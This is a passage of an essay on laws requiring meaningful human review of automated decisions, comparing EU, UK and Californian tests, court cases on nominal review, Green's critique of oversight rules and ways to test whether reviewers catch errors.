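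Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply just by adding a notice about automation bias to the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Experiments on general warnings have had mixed results, which supports their argument.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

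### The British and Californian tests

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't specify what a reviewer must know or do, but it lets the government define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. These provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

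Failing the British test usually doesn't make a decision unlawful, but the organisation must then tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it. Parliament made the opportunity to intervene sufficient in this test, which suggests that "meaningful human involvement" requires more.

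California describes the reviewer's job in the most detail. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because a business uses the output without human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these conditions isn't met, the business has to give notice before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

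An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency dropped this to make compliance simpler. Critics objected that companies could now escape the rules by adding a reviewer who does very little. They cited research on over-reliance and asked the agency to require enough time and resources for each review. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments, the agency called this addition unnecessary because reviewers must already analyse the output, which includes devoting the time and resources needed to do so. It added that reviewers need not examine "all" information. These replies would help someone challenging a hurried review, although a court might give them less weight than the rules themselves.

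| Law | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | Authority | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to be competent (guidelines) | Consider all relevant data (guidelines) | To change the decision (guidelines) | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Interpret output and notice malfunctions | To disregard or reverse output and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
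| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Take a "meaningful" part | Not specified | In force |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, and would require human verification when such systems assist with those decisions. The legislature's approval did not by itself make the bill law, so employers would have to check what the governor decided.

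### The recruiter who sees only a score

The recruiter has the authority that all these laws require but meets few of their other requirements. The result is clearest under California's test. The recruiter never reads the applications, which are plainly relevant to the decision, so the software has substantially replaced human decision-making.

The European guidelines lead to the same result, because the recruiter doesn't consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA judgment also supports this result, since a low score leads to rejection in 99% of cases. If the vendor calculates the scores, it may be making automated decisions of its own. In Britain the outcome is less certain because the Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, but the recruiter seems to contribute little. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the company would also have to show that the recruiter had the training and support to oversee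 the system.

An overall approval rate could hide the problem. Suppose the recruiter reads the 200 highest-scoring applications carefully and rejects half of them. The recruiter would have followed the software in 892 of 1,000 cases, or 89%, which looks like fairly independent review. Yet a low score would lead to rejection 99% of the time. An organisation should calculate the rate separately for recommendations that harm the person concerned.

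The company could give the recruiter the applications. If reading one properly takes three minutes, reading 800 takes 40 hours. If the log shows that the recruiter finished them in two hours, or nine seconds each, the company would struggle to convince a regulator that anyone had analysed them.

The harder case is a recruiter who spends the 40 hours and still rejects 792. That review would count as human involvement in California, and probably in Britain. Under the GDPR, it depends on how broadly courts read the SCHUFA judgment. On the broad reading, a careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate system might look the same as one who defers to it. An approval rate can't distinguish the two, so a court should also ask what the recruiter read, what reasons they recorded, and what happened when an application contradicted the score.

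Calling a system "advisory" might not keep it out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), providers can exempt some systems on the high-risk list if they judge that the systems only support human work and pose no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a supporting system's output decisive, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that scores job applicants would normally remain high-risk.

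### Cases of nominal review

The clearest judicial finding concerns Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, and Uber replied that specialist staff had investigated each case. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, or shown that they had spoken to the drivers in person.

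Uber lost in the appeal court because it could not show in enough detail what the staff had done, although the court did not establish that they ignored the evidence. Organisations that rely on human review should therefore keep records of who reviewed a case, what that person knew and what they examined.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. It treated Ola's fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles, which influenced how the company allocated rides, as automated decisions that Ola had to explain to drivers. Eight months later, the SCHUFA judgment also treated a score as a decision. The Ola ruling is less useful as an example of nominal review because it mainly concerned what the software did by itself.

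From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The researchers suggested that staff may have lacked time, feared repercussions from supervisors or believed the computer was objective. Nobody measured how often the profiles were wrong, and a person's correct profile is partly a matter of opinion. But if at least one profile in ten was wrong, staff corrected at most about 6% of the errors.

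Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, instead of a statute, determined which personal data it used. The Tribunal did not find that staff had failed to review the profiles. The government abandoned the scheme the following year. In Michigan's MiDAS system, too, a file could contain officials' names without much independent judgment, because staff often applied the computer's own rules.

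The best-known American example is still an allegation. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to internal documents, or about 100 hours in total. According to the report, software identified claims where the test or treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files.

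Cigna disputed this account. It said the process simply compared billing codes, did not use AI and covered mostly inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients then sued. If the figures are right, the doctors can't have examined individual files. Whether the law required them to depends on state insurance rules and the terms of each policy. California's new rules on automated decisions would not settle this, because the agency removed insurance from its list of significant decisions. Since 2025, a separate California law has required a licensed health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity.

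### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when organisations obey them. The 41 policies Green examined restrict fully automatic decisions, require that officials keep their discretion, or require meaningful human input. All of them rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from experiments that people mostly can't.

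The second step of the argument is that a government may feel able to use a flawed algorithm once an official has to approve each result, even if it could not defend using the algorithm without that approval. The official's presence reassures the public, and the agency and the vendor can blame the official when something goes wrong. If the official catches few errors, the approval rule has made a bad system easier to adopt without making it much safer.

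Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

The evidence on reviewers supports a weaker version of the first step. The testers who approved most of Claude Code's dangerous commands fit Green's description, but the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County do not, because they were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. Green's proposal to ask for evidence before relying on reviewers is still reasonable if some catch errors, others don't, and nobody can tell which from an organisation chart.

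The main reply to Green, made by Crootof, Kaminski and Price in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Besides correcting errors, a person can give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, or treat the affected individual with respect. A rejected applicant may reasonably want someone to hear their objection even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a similar priority, because it names automation bias and no other bias. Legislators seem more willing to tolerate people wrongly overruling a machine than wrongly following one.

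This reply justifies some forms of human involvement better than others. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs notice, reasons and access to someone who can reopen the case. A recruiter who approves scores beforehand provides none of these.

A nominal reviewer can even make a decision harder to contest. In Britain, the new provisions grant the rights to comment, contest and obtain human intervention only when a decision is solely automated. If the company persuades a regulator that the recruiter's involvement is meaningful, rejected applicants lose those rights. The GDPR and California's rules create a similar incentive. This is probably the best support for Green's concern, because an organisation can gain legally from adding a reviewer who doesn't help the applicant.

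A reviewer can also be blamed for a system they barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", and the recruiter with nine seconds per application is an example. Holding the company responsible for its decisions, whoever approved them, would avoid this unfairness. Someone at the company must still be able to stop the system, but that could be the manager who chose it.

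### Testing whether oversight works

Laux and Ruschemeier accept that oversight rules will remain and ask how to enforce them. A single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. A court would need data on many decisions or an experiment, and repeating the work under controlled conditions after a dispute would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told about the bias and check the recorded decision times for signs of inattention.

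They would prefer organisations to deal with the problem before a dispute arises. They think the technical standards accompanying the AI Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to update their safeguards as the evidence changed. The standards should also cover other biases, including algorithm aversion, because a law that addresses only automation bias could encourage systems that lead people to overrule the AI too often.

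The most demanding version would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators will require this for every high-risk system, given the cost, and instead suggest a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. A checklist is cheaper, but an organisation could complete it without learning whether its reviewers catch errors. Some tests would also be cheap, such as one with seeded errors at the hypothetical bank.

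The bank can run that test because it eventually learns which of its past payments were fraudulent, but a company usually doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Fairness is even harder to score. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the system fails. It would have passed if one more woman had got an interview. EU courts also don't judge discrimination by that ratio alone.

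For decisions like these, testers can still plant faults that nobody would dispute, such as a score attached to the wrong person's application, and check whether reviewers notice them. The recruiter who sees only names and scores would miss all of these faults.
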